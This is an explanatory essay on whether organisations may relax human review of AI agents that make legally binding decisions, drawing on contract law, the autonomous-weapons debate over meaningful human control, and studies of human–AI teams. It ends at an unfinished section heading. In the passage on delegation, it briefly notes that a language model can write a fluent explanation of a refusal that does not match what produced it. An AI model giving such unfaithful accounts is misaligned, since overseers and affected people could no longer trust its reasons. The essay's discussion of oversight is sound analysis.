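# Whether human control can be relaxed for AI agents that make legally binding decisions within narrow, proven tasks

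## Decisions with legal effect and the demand for human control

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only giving advice. It can file a form, send an order or change an entry in an official register. Some of these actions change what people may do, must do or are owed, and many laws and ethical frameworks require a human to control them. Organisations that deploy agents have an obvious interest in relaxing this requirement where an agent does one narrow job and has a record of doing it well. Whether they should be free to do so depends on what the requirement protects, and people who invoke it often mean different things by "control".

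### Acts with legal effect

An act with legal effect creates, changes or ends someone's rights or duties. For example, a retailer's stock program detects empty shelves and sends an order to a wholesaler's program, which accepts it. The two companies now owe each other goods and money, though nobody at either company was watching. In another case, a woman applies for a permit to park on her own street and the city's system refuses, so she risks a fine if she parks there. A system might also issue a prescription when a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets. The law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals, and a pharmacist would not accept the same prescription from someone without a licence.

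These acts bind people for different reasons, so automating them raises different doubts. A contract rests on agreement, and a company may not have agreed to a deal that none of its staff knew about. A public body refuses a permit under a statutory power, and the doubt is whether it used that power or merely let the refusal happen. For the prescription, it is unclear whether any professional acted at all.

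A system prepares a decision if a person must still adopt its output before anything changes in law, and makes the decision if its output changes someone's legal position with no further step. For example, when the city's program collects the applicant's records and drafts a refusal, the officer who reads and signs it makes the decision. The program makes the decision if it sends the refusal itself.

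In practice, software meant only to prepare a decision can easily end up making it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hiring process in which software scores video interviews, the employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go on to the next round. The employer still formally chooses whom to hire, but candidates below the mark are eliminated on the software's score alone. A permit program that only sorted applications into "complete" and "incomplete" would likewise decide against everyone in the incomplete pile if no officer ever opened it.

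In law, an agent is a person authorised to act on behalf of someone else, the principal. The agent owes the principal duties and can be sued for breaking them. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe duties or pay damages. When it orders stock or refuses a permit, this counts as an act of the company or city that uses it.

### Contracts that software makes

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, lets unattended software form contracts. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting with each other, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper who clicks a button and has reason to know that the click will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law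 determines the contract's terms. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means that starts an action or responds to one without an individual's review, so the term covers both a simple web shop from 1999 and an AI agent.

The drafters wrote in their official comment on section 14 that the intention to be bound, which a contract requires, comes from the programming and use of the machine. This was their answer to the objection that a program intends nothing. On this view, the retailer agreed to buy when it set the program running with certain instructions, and the later orders only carry out that agreement.

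The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) extends much the same approach to other countries. UNCITRAL is the United Nations commission on trade law, and its model laws are templates that bind nobody until a country enacts them. Under the 2024 law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in the system's actions. Those actions are attributed to whichever party the two sides agreed on or, if they made no such agreement, to the person who uses the system. If a system does something that its user could not reasonably have expected, and the other side knew or should have known this, the other side may not rely on that action. For example, a wholesaler whose program received an order for a million umbrellas from a corner shop's system could not hold the shop to it.

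These two texts cover contracts and should not be read as a general licence. The Uniform Act leaves other substantive law in place, including any rule that only a physician may prescribe. Contracts came first because both companies chose to trade through software, unlike the woman who wants to park on her street. Each company can also limit what its program may spend, and money will repair most of what goes wrong.

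### Control over each decision and control over the system

In automated contracting, people exercise control when they set up the program, and no one looks at the individual deals. Most demands for human control of official and professional decisions are based instead on the idea that a person looks at every case.

That person can come in at different moments. Under review before effect, someone must approve each decision first, as when the officer reads a draft refusal and releases it. Under review after effect, each refusal takes effect at once and someone checks it later. Sampling review covers only a share of the decisions, perhaps one refusal in twenty. How much an organisation gives up by moving away from review before effect depends a good deal on whether it can undo the act. The city can cancel a fine and apologise, but nobody can recall a tablet that the patient has already swallowed.

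These controls apply to single decisions, but people can also control the system as a whole. They choose its scope, meaning the cases, actions, people, amounts and period for which they authorise it. They write its rules, test it, monitor its results and keep the power to switch it off. They also decide when it must escalate, meaning hand a case to a person because it is uncertain or outside the scope.

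An organisation can have strong control over individual decisions but little over the rules that produce them, or the reverse. If an officer in a permit office signs every refusal but no one there can change the rule behind them, the officer can stop a bad refusal, but the rule will keep producing more like it. If the office instead tests and adjusts its rules every month but never reads individual files, its average results may be excellent while one applicant still gets a decision that any sensible person would have stopped.

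### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, made the phrase central to that debate through policy papers circulated from 2013. The organisation wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks.

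*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, derives the demand for human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness of what is going on, has no substantive control. From the start, then, the people who wanted a human in charge did not think that a human's presence was enough. The second premise applies directly to a permit officer who clicks "approve" all the way down a list.

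Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" was a placeholder, meant mainly to signal that governments still had to negotiate the content, including whether people were to control the technology, the wider situation of its use, or each attack. Their own requirements were fairly modest. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. Human action should be timely, with a chance to intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable to a certain standard. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and for very fast systems the intervention might come from another system or process. They wanted these safeguards before, during and after hostilities, and they held that human control must extend beyond general planning to the level of the attack.

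Later writers distinguished the options more sharply. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reports three policies that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under "boxed" autonomy, a person sets the limits within which the system operates. Under "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised" autonomy, people watch the system at all times and step in when they must. In the permit office, denied autonomy means that a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. Boxed autonomy means that people control the system by limiting its scope, which is what anyone who wants to relax review for narrow tasks has in mind.

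Armed forces already relax human control in a similar way for some narrow tasks. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gave the example of warship missile defence in an interview carried by Head Topics in November 2026, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. When a missile approaches at very high speed, the crew oversees the system but does not approve each strike. Gisel considered the risks relatively limited because the ship is on the high seas and the incoming missiles have identifiable signatures. He was far more worried about munitions that loiter in search of an enemy radar and may find one on a site that civilians also use. He added that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates a weapon but before it fires. A narrow setting therefore helps as long as the conditions that made it safe do not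 change after the human steps back.

States have argued over the same point under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their drafts replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2025 the chair of the expert group asked what the new phrase meant. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, one option before the delegates was that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

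The group's final report, adopted by consensus in September 2026, does not really settle this. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed its affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The organisation also complained that the text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the first two of which come first on Roff and Moyes's list. Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing session. A few days later, Russia's delegate argued that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, while Austria's warned against a myriad of national interpretations. Both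 statements are in the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

A further difficulty is that control over a system as a whole requires someone to know what the system includes. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and analytical software, this combination may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to fix it in advance. An AI agent in an office presents the same problem when it calls on other companies' databases and models.

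As of December 2026 there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, but with no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

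### Tracking and tracing

While diplomats argued over wording, philosophers tried to define meaningful human control. They worried about the responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The main account comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018), which adapts a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper applies this idea to whole systems of people and machines and sets out two conditions for meaningful human control.

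Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain it with a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature. Someone who changes jobs only for a higher salary tracks money, whatever she believes about her love of the work.

The city introduced parking permits so that residents could park near their homes. Its program refuses any application whose address differs from the one in the population register. This usually works because most entries are correct. But the register lags by some weeks, so the program refuses a woman who has just moved in, even though the permits are meant for residents like her. In her case the program tracks the state of the register rather than the city's reason for having permits.

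Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system, both technically and morally. In the permit office, this could be the official who chose the address rule, knows about the lag in the register, and knows what a refusal means to a nurse who comes home at three in the morning. The condition fails if only the vendor's engineers understand the code and only the officers understand permits, because nobody then has both kinds of understanding.

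Neither condition mentions a person who approves each decision. Calvert describes meaningful human control as a way for people to control a system even when they are not in operational control of it, and he cites Merel Ekelhof's argument that military control is spread across many people, some with no direct link to the weapon. So an office that reviews every refusal can fail both conditions if its officers sign without understanding and the newcomer still gets her refusal, while an office that reviews none can in principle meet both. This is probably the account's most useful contribution to the question of relaxing control. But Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven offered tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, and a system that meets them might still lack something else that control requires.

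The account also leaves open whose reasons count. Research on automated driving, which Calvert reviews, places reasons on a scale from distal ones, such as society's values, to proximal ones, such as the driver's. In the parking case, the councillors want fewer cars in the centre, the residents want a space, and the officer at the desk wants to help the person in front of her. A program that faithfully follows the councillors will look unresponsive to the officer. Someone has to decide whose reasons the system should track, and measuring its behaviour cannot settle this.

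### Four properties, and a parking permit

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, tried to turn the two conditions into something an engineer could build. They reached their four properties by collecting ideas and sorting them into themes. They illustrated the properties with an imagined automated car and the imagined hiring system but did not test them on a working system, so the properties are best read as a considered checklist.

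Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues begin with an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations, which they call the moral operational design domain. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which automation is designed to work; outside it the human driver is responsible. The moral domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For permits, the technical domain might be renewals by applicants with one registered car and a matching address. The program could just as easily process an application from a daily carer, or from a woman who keeps her new address out of the register because she is hiding from a violent husband. The city may well conclude that the program should not decide such cases and have it escalate them.

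The domain must be written down, and something must also keep the system inside it, as geofencing keeps a drone inside an area. Moral limits are harder to enforce than geographical ones. The paper predicts that their edges will stay blurred and argues that people, not the AI, should make the conscious decision when a case calls for a departure from them. It also accepts that some settings may be ones that should have no AI agent at all.

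Another property is that the humans and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the task, of each other and of their surroundings. To an officer, "resident" means someone who lives on the street, but the program may define it as someone listed in the register on the first of the month. A student, or a father who has his children every other week, can be a resident in one sense and not in the other. The two sides can also misjudge who does what. The paper's example is a driver who believes the car is in control while the car is set up for the driver to be in control. In the permit office, the officers may suppose the program checks for hardship, when it treats every file without a hardship flag as cleared.

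The paper also requires that people have both the ability and the authority to control the system, in proportion to their responsibility. Drawing on research on human–machine systems, it holds that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. An officer with an "override" button has authority, but if she has six hundred files to clear by five o'clock and cannot see why the program refused any of them, she lacks the ability, and it is unfair to hold her responsible for the result. The paper makes the same point about a manager who only signs off on an AI's hiring recommendations. Even with enough time, people tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which is called automation bias. The paper warns organisations against using a reviewer who cannot control the system as a scapegoat.

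Finally, the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Every refusal the program sends should be traceable, through records that an outsider can inspect, to a human decision, such as a named official's approval of this version of the address rule on a given date, knowing that it would turn away some people who had just moved in. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did. It is also the requirement for which a system without case-by-case review needs the strongest evidence. An officer's signature on each letter at least puts a name in the file, however little the signature may mean. Without it, the only human decisions are the earlier ones about rules and scope, so an applicant who wants to know who refused her has to be able to reach the people who made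 them.

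## The argument for relaxing control, and what reliability cannot settle

Suppose the permit office finds that its officers release almost everything the program drafts, and that reading the drafts takes up most of their week. The city would like the officers to stop reading them. Its argument rests on four premises, and the same four apply to any other deploying organisation. A deploying organisation is the body that puts a system to work and on whose behalf the system acts.

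1. Human control over single decisions exists to prevent wrong outcomes.
2. Within its scope, the system does no worse alone than it does with a human reviewer.
3. The system stays within its scope.
4. The organisation can secure in another way whatever else human control secures.

If all four hold, the organisation may relax control over single decisions within that scope.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and only evidence about reviewers, tests and technical limits can support them. Premise 2 can also be true of a system that is usually wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that charged people with benefit fraud without any human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The reviewers roughly halved the error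 rate, so premise 2 was false in Michigan. But if they had caught no errors, premise 2 would have been true even though the system was wrong about nine times out of ten. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to add that the system is good enough for the decision at stake.

Premises 1 and 4 concern the purpose of human control, which no measurement of the system can settle. If premise 1 fully described that purpose, premise 4 would be unnecessary. The argument includes premise 4 because few people believe that human control serves only to prevent wrong outcomes.

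### The case against putting a person back

The argument for relaxing control is strongest in engineering. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues ask why anyone must put a human operator back into a system that demonstrably meets its safety requirements. Designers removed the operator to improve speed, accuracy and safety. If an operator must now approve everything, either the system slows to the operator's pace or the operator keeps up by approving decisions without checking them. Nobody can supervise every decision an underwater vehicle makes, because water absorbs radio waves, sound signals arrive late and cables have limited reach.

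Albrecht and colleagues would find it hard to name a remaining ethical barrier to a self-driving car if its makers could clearly show that it was safe enough. They think other safeguards can replace human control, but only if the risk is demonstrably low and the area of use raises no special ethical concerns. They cite the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which call for more testing and stricter governance when there is less human oversight. Where it matters greatly that a person can answer for each decision, as with weapons, they reject full autonomy however safe it is and would have AI assist a human decision-maker instead.

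So even these sceptics about human control do not think proven safety is enough. Their condition about special ethical concerns has the same role as premise 4, and a safety case cannot show that an organisation meets it. An underwater vehicle can steer round a rock without anyone being owed an explanation, but a permit program makes decisions about people, who are owed one.

### What the person is there to do

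Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in a process rarely say what they want that human to do. They list nine possible roles, including less admirable ones such as keeping a professional in a job or taking the blame. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini name three functions of that control: a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, a basis for accountability, and a guarantee that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. For acts with legal effect, six purposes seem to matter most.

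Better performance can serve the purpose named in premise 1, catching errors, at least for people taken together. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct result. The Constitution requires a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. On tasks that either could do, Huq expects machine learning to make fewer errors than most human decision-makers, so a concern for accuracy will often favour the machine. But he worries about who bears the remaining errors. A permit program that is wrong in one case in a hundred may be wrong mostly about students and people who have just moved. Huq treats this as a problem of equality, and doubts that going back to more error-prone humans would solve it.

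A rule can also give the wrong answer when everyone applies it correctly, so people want someone who can adapt it to unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. The assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who objects to transfusions. Better performance only partly solves this problem. Developers can train a system to recognise some unusual cases and escalate them, but they measure its performance against known right answers, and a case that nobody foresaw may have no agreed answer. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully assess a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. But as Crootof and colleagues note, an office that tailors every decision to the person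 no longer treats like cases alike.

The woman who has just moved in would also like to tell somebody that she has. Huq separates two things she may want, which are simply to take part and to give reasons. Her reasons may be facts that the program lacks (her entry in the register is three weeks out of date) or grounds for an exception (the city created these permits for people like her). A more accurate system would need fewer facts from her. Huq was writing about predictive tools, which seemed unable to take account of anything a person might say. An AI agent built on a language model can read her letter and act on it, so this part of the objection has weakened since 2020. Greater accuracy does not settle whether it counts as a hearing when only software has read the letter. A formal chance to reply can also be of little use. MIDAS sent questionnaires to the people it had flagged, often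 to mailboxes that nobody monitored, and when no answer came the state began to take their wages and tax refunds.

Someone who is refused without reasons cannot tell whether to accept the refusal or fight it. A program could be right 999 times in a thousand without giving anyone a reason. But a human reviewer does not reliably give reasons either. An officer who has no idea why the software recommended a refusal can only make up a plausible reason afterwards. The need for reasons therefore supports a duty to explain more than it supports requiring a human to sign the decision. The signature may still affect how people see the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI's part in it grew, although the origin of the data mattered far more.

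Whether public power stays in accountable hands depends on who decides, not on how good the decisions are. The law gives the city the power to refuse permits, and somebody has to answer to the council and the courts for how the city uses it. Greater accuracy does not make a program more answerable. A reviewer without real control over the decision cannot provide that accountability, and Crootof and colleagues warn that she may only serve as a "liability sponge" who takes blame that belongs to others.

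The sixth purpose is the ability to refuse. Someone who must approve an act can decline to, even when the rules allow the act. Performance means doing correctly what the rules allow, so even perfect performance cannot replace the ability to refuse.

Many people would group most of these purposes under dignity. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the dignity argument. In the weak form, a human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening or considering the context, so this form adds nothing to the six purposes. In the strong form, a human's participation shows respect in itself. If that is true of every significant decision, then nothing can replace the human, premise 4 is false, and the argument for relaxing control fails.

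The strong form, however, implies that an officer who clicks through six hundred refusals without reading them still shows respect, because she is as human as one who reads them. Huq declines to rest anything on the word "dignity" until someone specifies what it means, and he mentions a survey that found five different uses of it in US Supreme Court opinions alone. The strong form may well be right about a few acts, such as a criminal sentence, where one purpose is for a community to condemn what somebody did, but it is hard to believe about parking.

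Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. The argument can still hold, but it now depends almost entirely on premise 4, which the organisation has to defend separately for each purpose.

### The freedom not to use a power

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) centre their case against autonomous weapons on the ability to refuse. They object to such weapons even while granting, for the sake of argument, that the weapons may obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

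The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to, and sometimes soldiers hold back. Shany and Shereshevsky cite George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not. An autonomous weapon that finds a lawful target attacks it. Armies that rely on such weapons might go from using lawful force selectively to using it constantly against everyone they may lawfully attack. The person targeted also loses the hope that someone might hold back, and Shany and Shereshevsky think that a dignified life includes the sense that its course is still open.

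They base this objection simply on a soldier's ability to choose, even on a whim. They do not appeal to compassion, because soldiers also feel rage and fear, and anyone who counts their mercy must count their cruelty too. Greater accuracy cannot resolve the objection and might even strengthen it, since a more accurate weapon would miss fewer of the people whom a soldier might have spared.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that the objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons performed dramatically better than people and greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that the argument from the permissive structure of the law would weaken if engineers built a weapon that sometimes held back as people do. They are less sure that such a weapon would restore agency, because its mercy would itself follow a program.

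In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) treat modern warfare as a use of executive power against individuals, and argue that it should be governed by administrative law's duty to exercise discretion properly. That duty ordinarily applies to officials in a permit office, but only where they have discretion.

Often she has none. If the city's rules entitle every resident with a car to a permit, an officer who refuses one on a whim breaks the law. So does an officer who grants one to a friend from another district, and if the street has forty spaces, some resident now has nowhere to park. Orwell's mercy took nothing that anyone else had a right to, but a clerk's mercy often does. The stakes are also lower, since a parking permit seldom decides the course of anyone's life. And the city can show mercy later by cancelling a fine next month, so the power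 to hold back need not be used before the fine takes effect.

The objection applies much better to burdens that the law allows but does not require. A lender may sue any borrower who is ninety days behind, but does not have to. While a clerk has to prepare each claim, the lender sues some borrowers and leaves others alone, because the sum is small, the borrower has written about an illness, or the clerk has run out of time. An AI agent that files a correct claim against every one of them makes no mistakes, but it sues people the lender would previously have left alone. Crootof and colleagues count this kind of friction among the roles of a human in the loop, because many harms come from the speed of algorithms. The same applies to fines and evictions. An organisation that removes the reviewer from such decisions should decide openly how much of its power to use, because the clerk's reluctance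 will no longer limit it.

It is less clear that the objection supports the way most offices review decisions before they take effect. Shany and Shereshevsky find military software that only recommends targets compatible with human agency, even if officers defer to it heavily, because an officer keeps the formal capacity to say no. By that standard, the permit officer who clicks "approve" all the way down the list is exercising choice. Roff and Moyes would disagree, since they denied that such a person has any substantive control. If formal capacity is enough, review protects the applicant very little; otherwise, one has to know how often reviewers actually say no.

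### What a delegate may decide

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American administrative law handles the delegation of power to expert agencies. Congress creates these agencies because it lacks their expertise, so it cannot easily judge their work, and they may drift from their public purpose. An organisation that hands decisions to an AI system faces much the same problem. Caputo writes about AI systems that help to govern AI, for instance by setting risk thresholds, but the lessons apply at least as well to narrower tasks.

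Administrative law does not treat reliance on a more competent body as a failure. Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do everything its agencies do. But an agency's competence does not alone determine how much power it receives. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major significance it must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating. Caputo suggests that some matters may be best left non-delegable. For the permit office, "decide applications sensibly" would set no limits on discretion, whereas "grant a permit to anyone who lives on the street and has one car registered there" would be an intelligible principle, provided the council has defined "lives on the street."

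Caputo recalls that in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them, because deference gave them too much autonomy with too little oversight. An AI system also interprets its instructions whenever their wording doesn't fully cover a case. It may apply a rule thousands of times a day, but someone else should make the final decision about what the rule means.

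The checks in Caputo's account are mostly procedural, because judges who cannot tell whether an agency chose the right chemical limit can still tell whether it gave reasons and considered the whole record. The agency must give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of later. People affected by a new rule can comment before it takes effect, and they often know things the agency does not. A resident could have told the city about the lag in its register. In one example, about how a company allocates its safety testing, Caputo adds human sign-off for very large shifts.

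Caputo presents all this as preliminary, and says that administrative law does not fit AI governance in many areas. The comparison is probably weakest on the requirement to give true reasons. A court can question an agency's staff and read their memos, but a language model can write a fluent explanation of a refusal whether or not it matches what produced the refusal. He hopes that research into models' internal workings, and monitoring of the reasoning they write out before they answer, could eventually give more assurance than anyone has about human officials. Until then, an office is safer basing each refusal on a written rule that an outsider can apply to the same facts and get the same answer.

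Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to loosen control. For weapons, they make close human control the default and allow looser control only as an agreed exception, which must state the mission, the place and how the weapon works. The looser arrangement must still perform all three functions they assign to human control. They would allow a ship's missile defences to fire under supervision, but they rule out full autonomy altogether. An office that followed this approach would write an exception for permit renewals with a matching address and show how each purpose of review is still met in those cases, rather than ask whether its AI is trustworthy in general.

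### Moving control to the design of the system

Defenders of relaxation reply that removing the reviewer shifts human control to the people who design and supervise the system. Huq notes that people shape every machine decision in advance by choosing the data and adjusting the model. A demand for a human decision is therefore a demand that a person step in after the machine has classified a particular applicant, and he asks why that timing should matter so much. He considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider social effects, and concludes that none of them yields a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* puts the idea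 more simply, as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Control over the design lets an office fix a bad rule at its source, and it avoids the errors that case-by-case correction can add. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines a system that grades students, in which mainly wealthy parents appeal against low marks that their children deserve. If fallible humans then raise those marks, the total number of errors grows. Insisting on human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over its decisions found far fewer.

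The obvious objection is that nobody then considers the individual. Huq himself describes the feeling that it is little comfort to know an engineer once calibrated the machine. Solove and Matsumi (2024) develop the objection further, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations and that automated systems rely too much on quantifiable information. An office that switches to such a system may believe it is making the same decisions faster when it is in fact making different ones. Huq accepts something close to this, since he would not let machines make ethical or morally charged judgments.

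He also retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person checked. The people who supervise such a system see error rates, and this system's error rate might have been excellent. They could have improved its average results for years without learning that it had wrongly flagged Taylor.

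The weight of this objection depends on whether anything about the person could properly change the result. If the permit turns only on the address, and the address is correct, an officer has nothing left to consider and could review the file only as a courtesy. If the address may be wrong, or the rule allows exceptions, the applicant needs to reach someone who can change the decision before the harm becomes permanent. An office can provide that access without having a person read every file. But access on request works only for people who know about it and have the time and confidence to ask. The people whom MIDAS accused through notices sent to a forgotten mailbox would not have asked. Where many of the people affected are likely to stay silent, the office has to look for its own mistakes.

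### A late-fee refund and a missed deadline

The first example is a phone company that charges €12 for late payment. It authorises an AI agent to refund the fee once a year to any customer who paid within a week of the due date, and to refuse all other requests. A wrong refusal costs the customer €12, which the company can return the next day. The agent can read what the customer writes and cite the rule as its reason. Shany and Shereshevsky's worry about pre-programmed mercy has little force here, because the annual refund is already pre-programmed mercy and nobody feels diminished by receiving it. The company can meet premise 4 by staffing a telephone line and having somebody review the pattern of refusals.

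Some customers in the queue paid late and are asking for a favour, while others paid on time, had their payment recorded late by the company, and are asking for their own money back. The agent may settle requests for favours on its own. When a customer disputes the date of payment, the agent should escalate unless the company's records prove her right, because refusing a customer who did pay on time would deny her money she is owed.

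Software would need more than a calendar to apply even a fixed deadline in a deportation case, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsalvo Velázquez v. Bondi* (2025) shows. Hugo Monsalvo Velázquez had come to the United States unlawfully as a teenager and raised a family in Colorado. The Board of Immigration Appeals gave him 60 days to leave voluntarily or file a motion to reopen his case. The sixtieth day, 11 December 2021, was a Saturday. His lawyer sent the motion by overnight delivery on the Friday, and the Board accepted it for filing on the Monday but then ruled that it was too late. He now faced removal, fines and ten years without access to most kinds of immigration relief.

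The dispute was over whether a 60-day deadline that ends on a weekend moves to Monday, not over how many days had passed. An immigration judge had told the man that it does. The Board ruled that it does not, and a federal appeals court agreed, though another appeals court had read the same statute the other way in 2012. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the deadline moves to the next business day.

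A program that followed the Board's reading would have matched the Board's decision in every case and been wrong about every deadline that fell on a weekend. Testing it against the Board's own decisions could not have revealed the error. Human review before decisions took effect did not prevent it either, since people made the error, and they raised the point without prompting from the government. Monsalvo got it corrected because he could challenge the reading in his own case, before a court with the authority to say what the rule meant. That took more than three years, and software that started a removal as soon as a deadline passed could have sent many people out of the country in the meantime.

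Shany and Shereshevsky's objection applies fully here too. Once the period has expired, officials may detain and remove the person, and an automatic trigger would make detention and removal certain. The immigration authorities could still let software count the days and accept every motion that arrives in time. Any finding that a motion is late should go to an official with the authority to question the rule as well as the arithmetic, and removal should wait until a court has had the chance to question both.

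## What a human reviewer adds

Premise 2 of the argument for relaxing control is that, within its scope, a system does no worse alone than with a human reviewer. Researchers can test this. If the permit officers who read the program's drafts don't make its decisions more accurate, the city can stop the reviews without making more mistakes, although it may lose some of the other benefits of review.

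The test has to compare the system alone with the system and a reviewer together. Many studies instead compare the pair with a person working alone. Those studies can show the city whether a program would help its officers, but not whether review by an officer improves the results.

### People, machines and the pair

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a permit officer does. In tasks such as writing, the pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the difference could have been due to chance.

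The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but the pair beat both when people were better (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%. The same design with photographs of birds gave 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. These findings are a problem for the case for human review of narrow, proven tasks, because organisations choose those tasks on the grounds that the system does them well.

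In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. They drew on 420 mostly newer papers and found the same pattern. Pairs of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the much smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI alone. Results varied a great deal between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office.

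*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment fairly close to office work, in which 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits answered 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food stamps. Those who worked without help answered 49% correctly. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how often it was right. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76%, about 20 points lower than if they had copied every suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds. The caseworkers were rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, often about rules they did not deal with every day.

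### Automation bias

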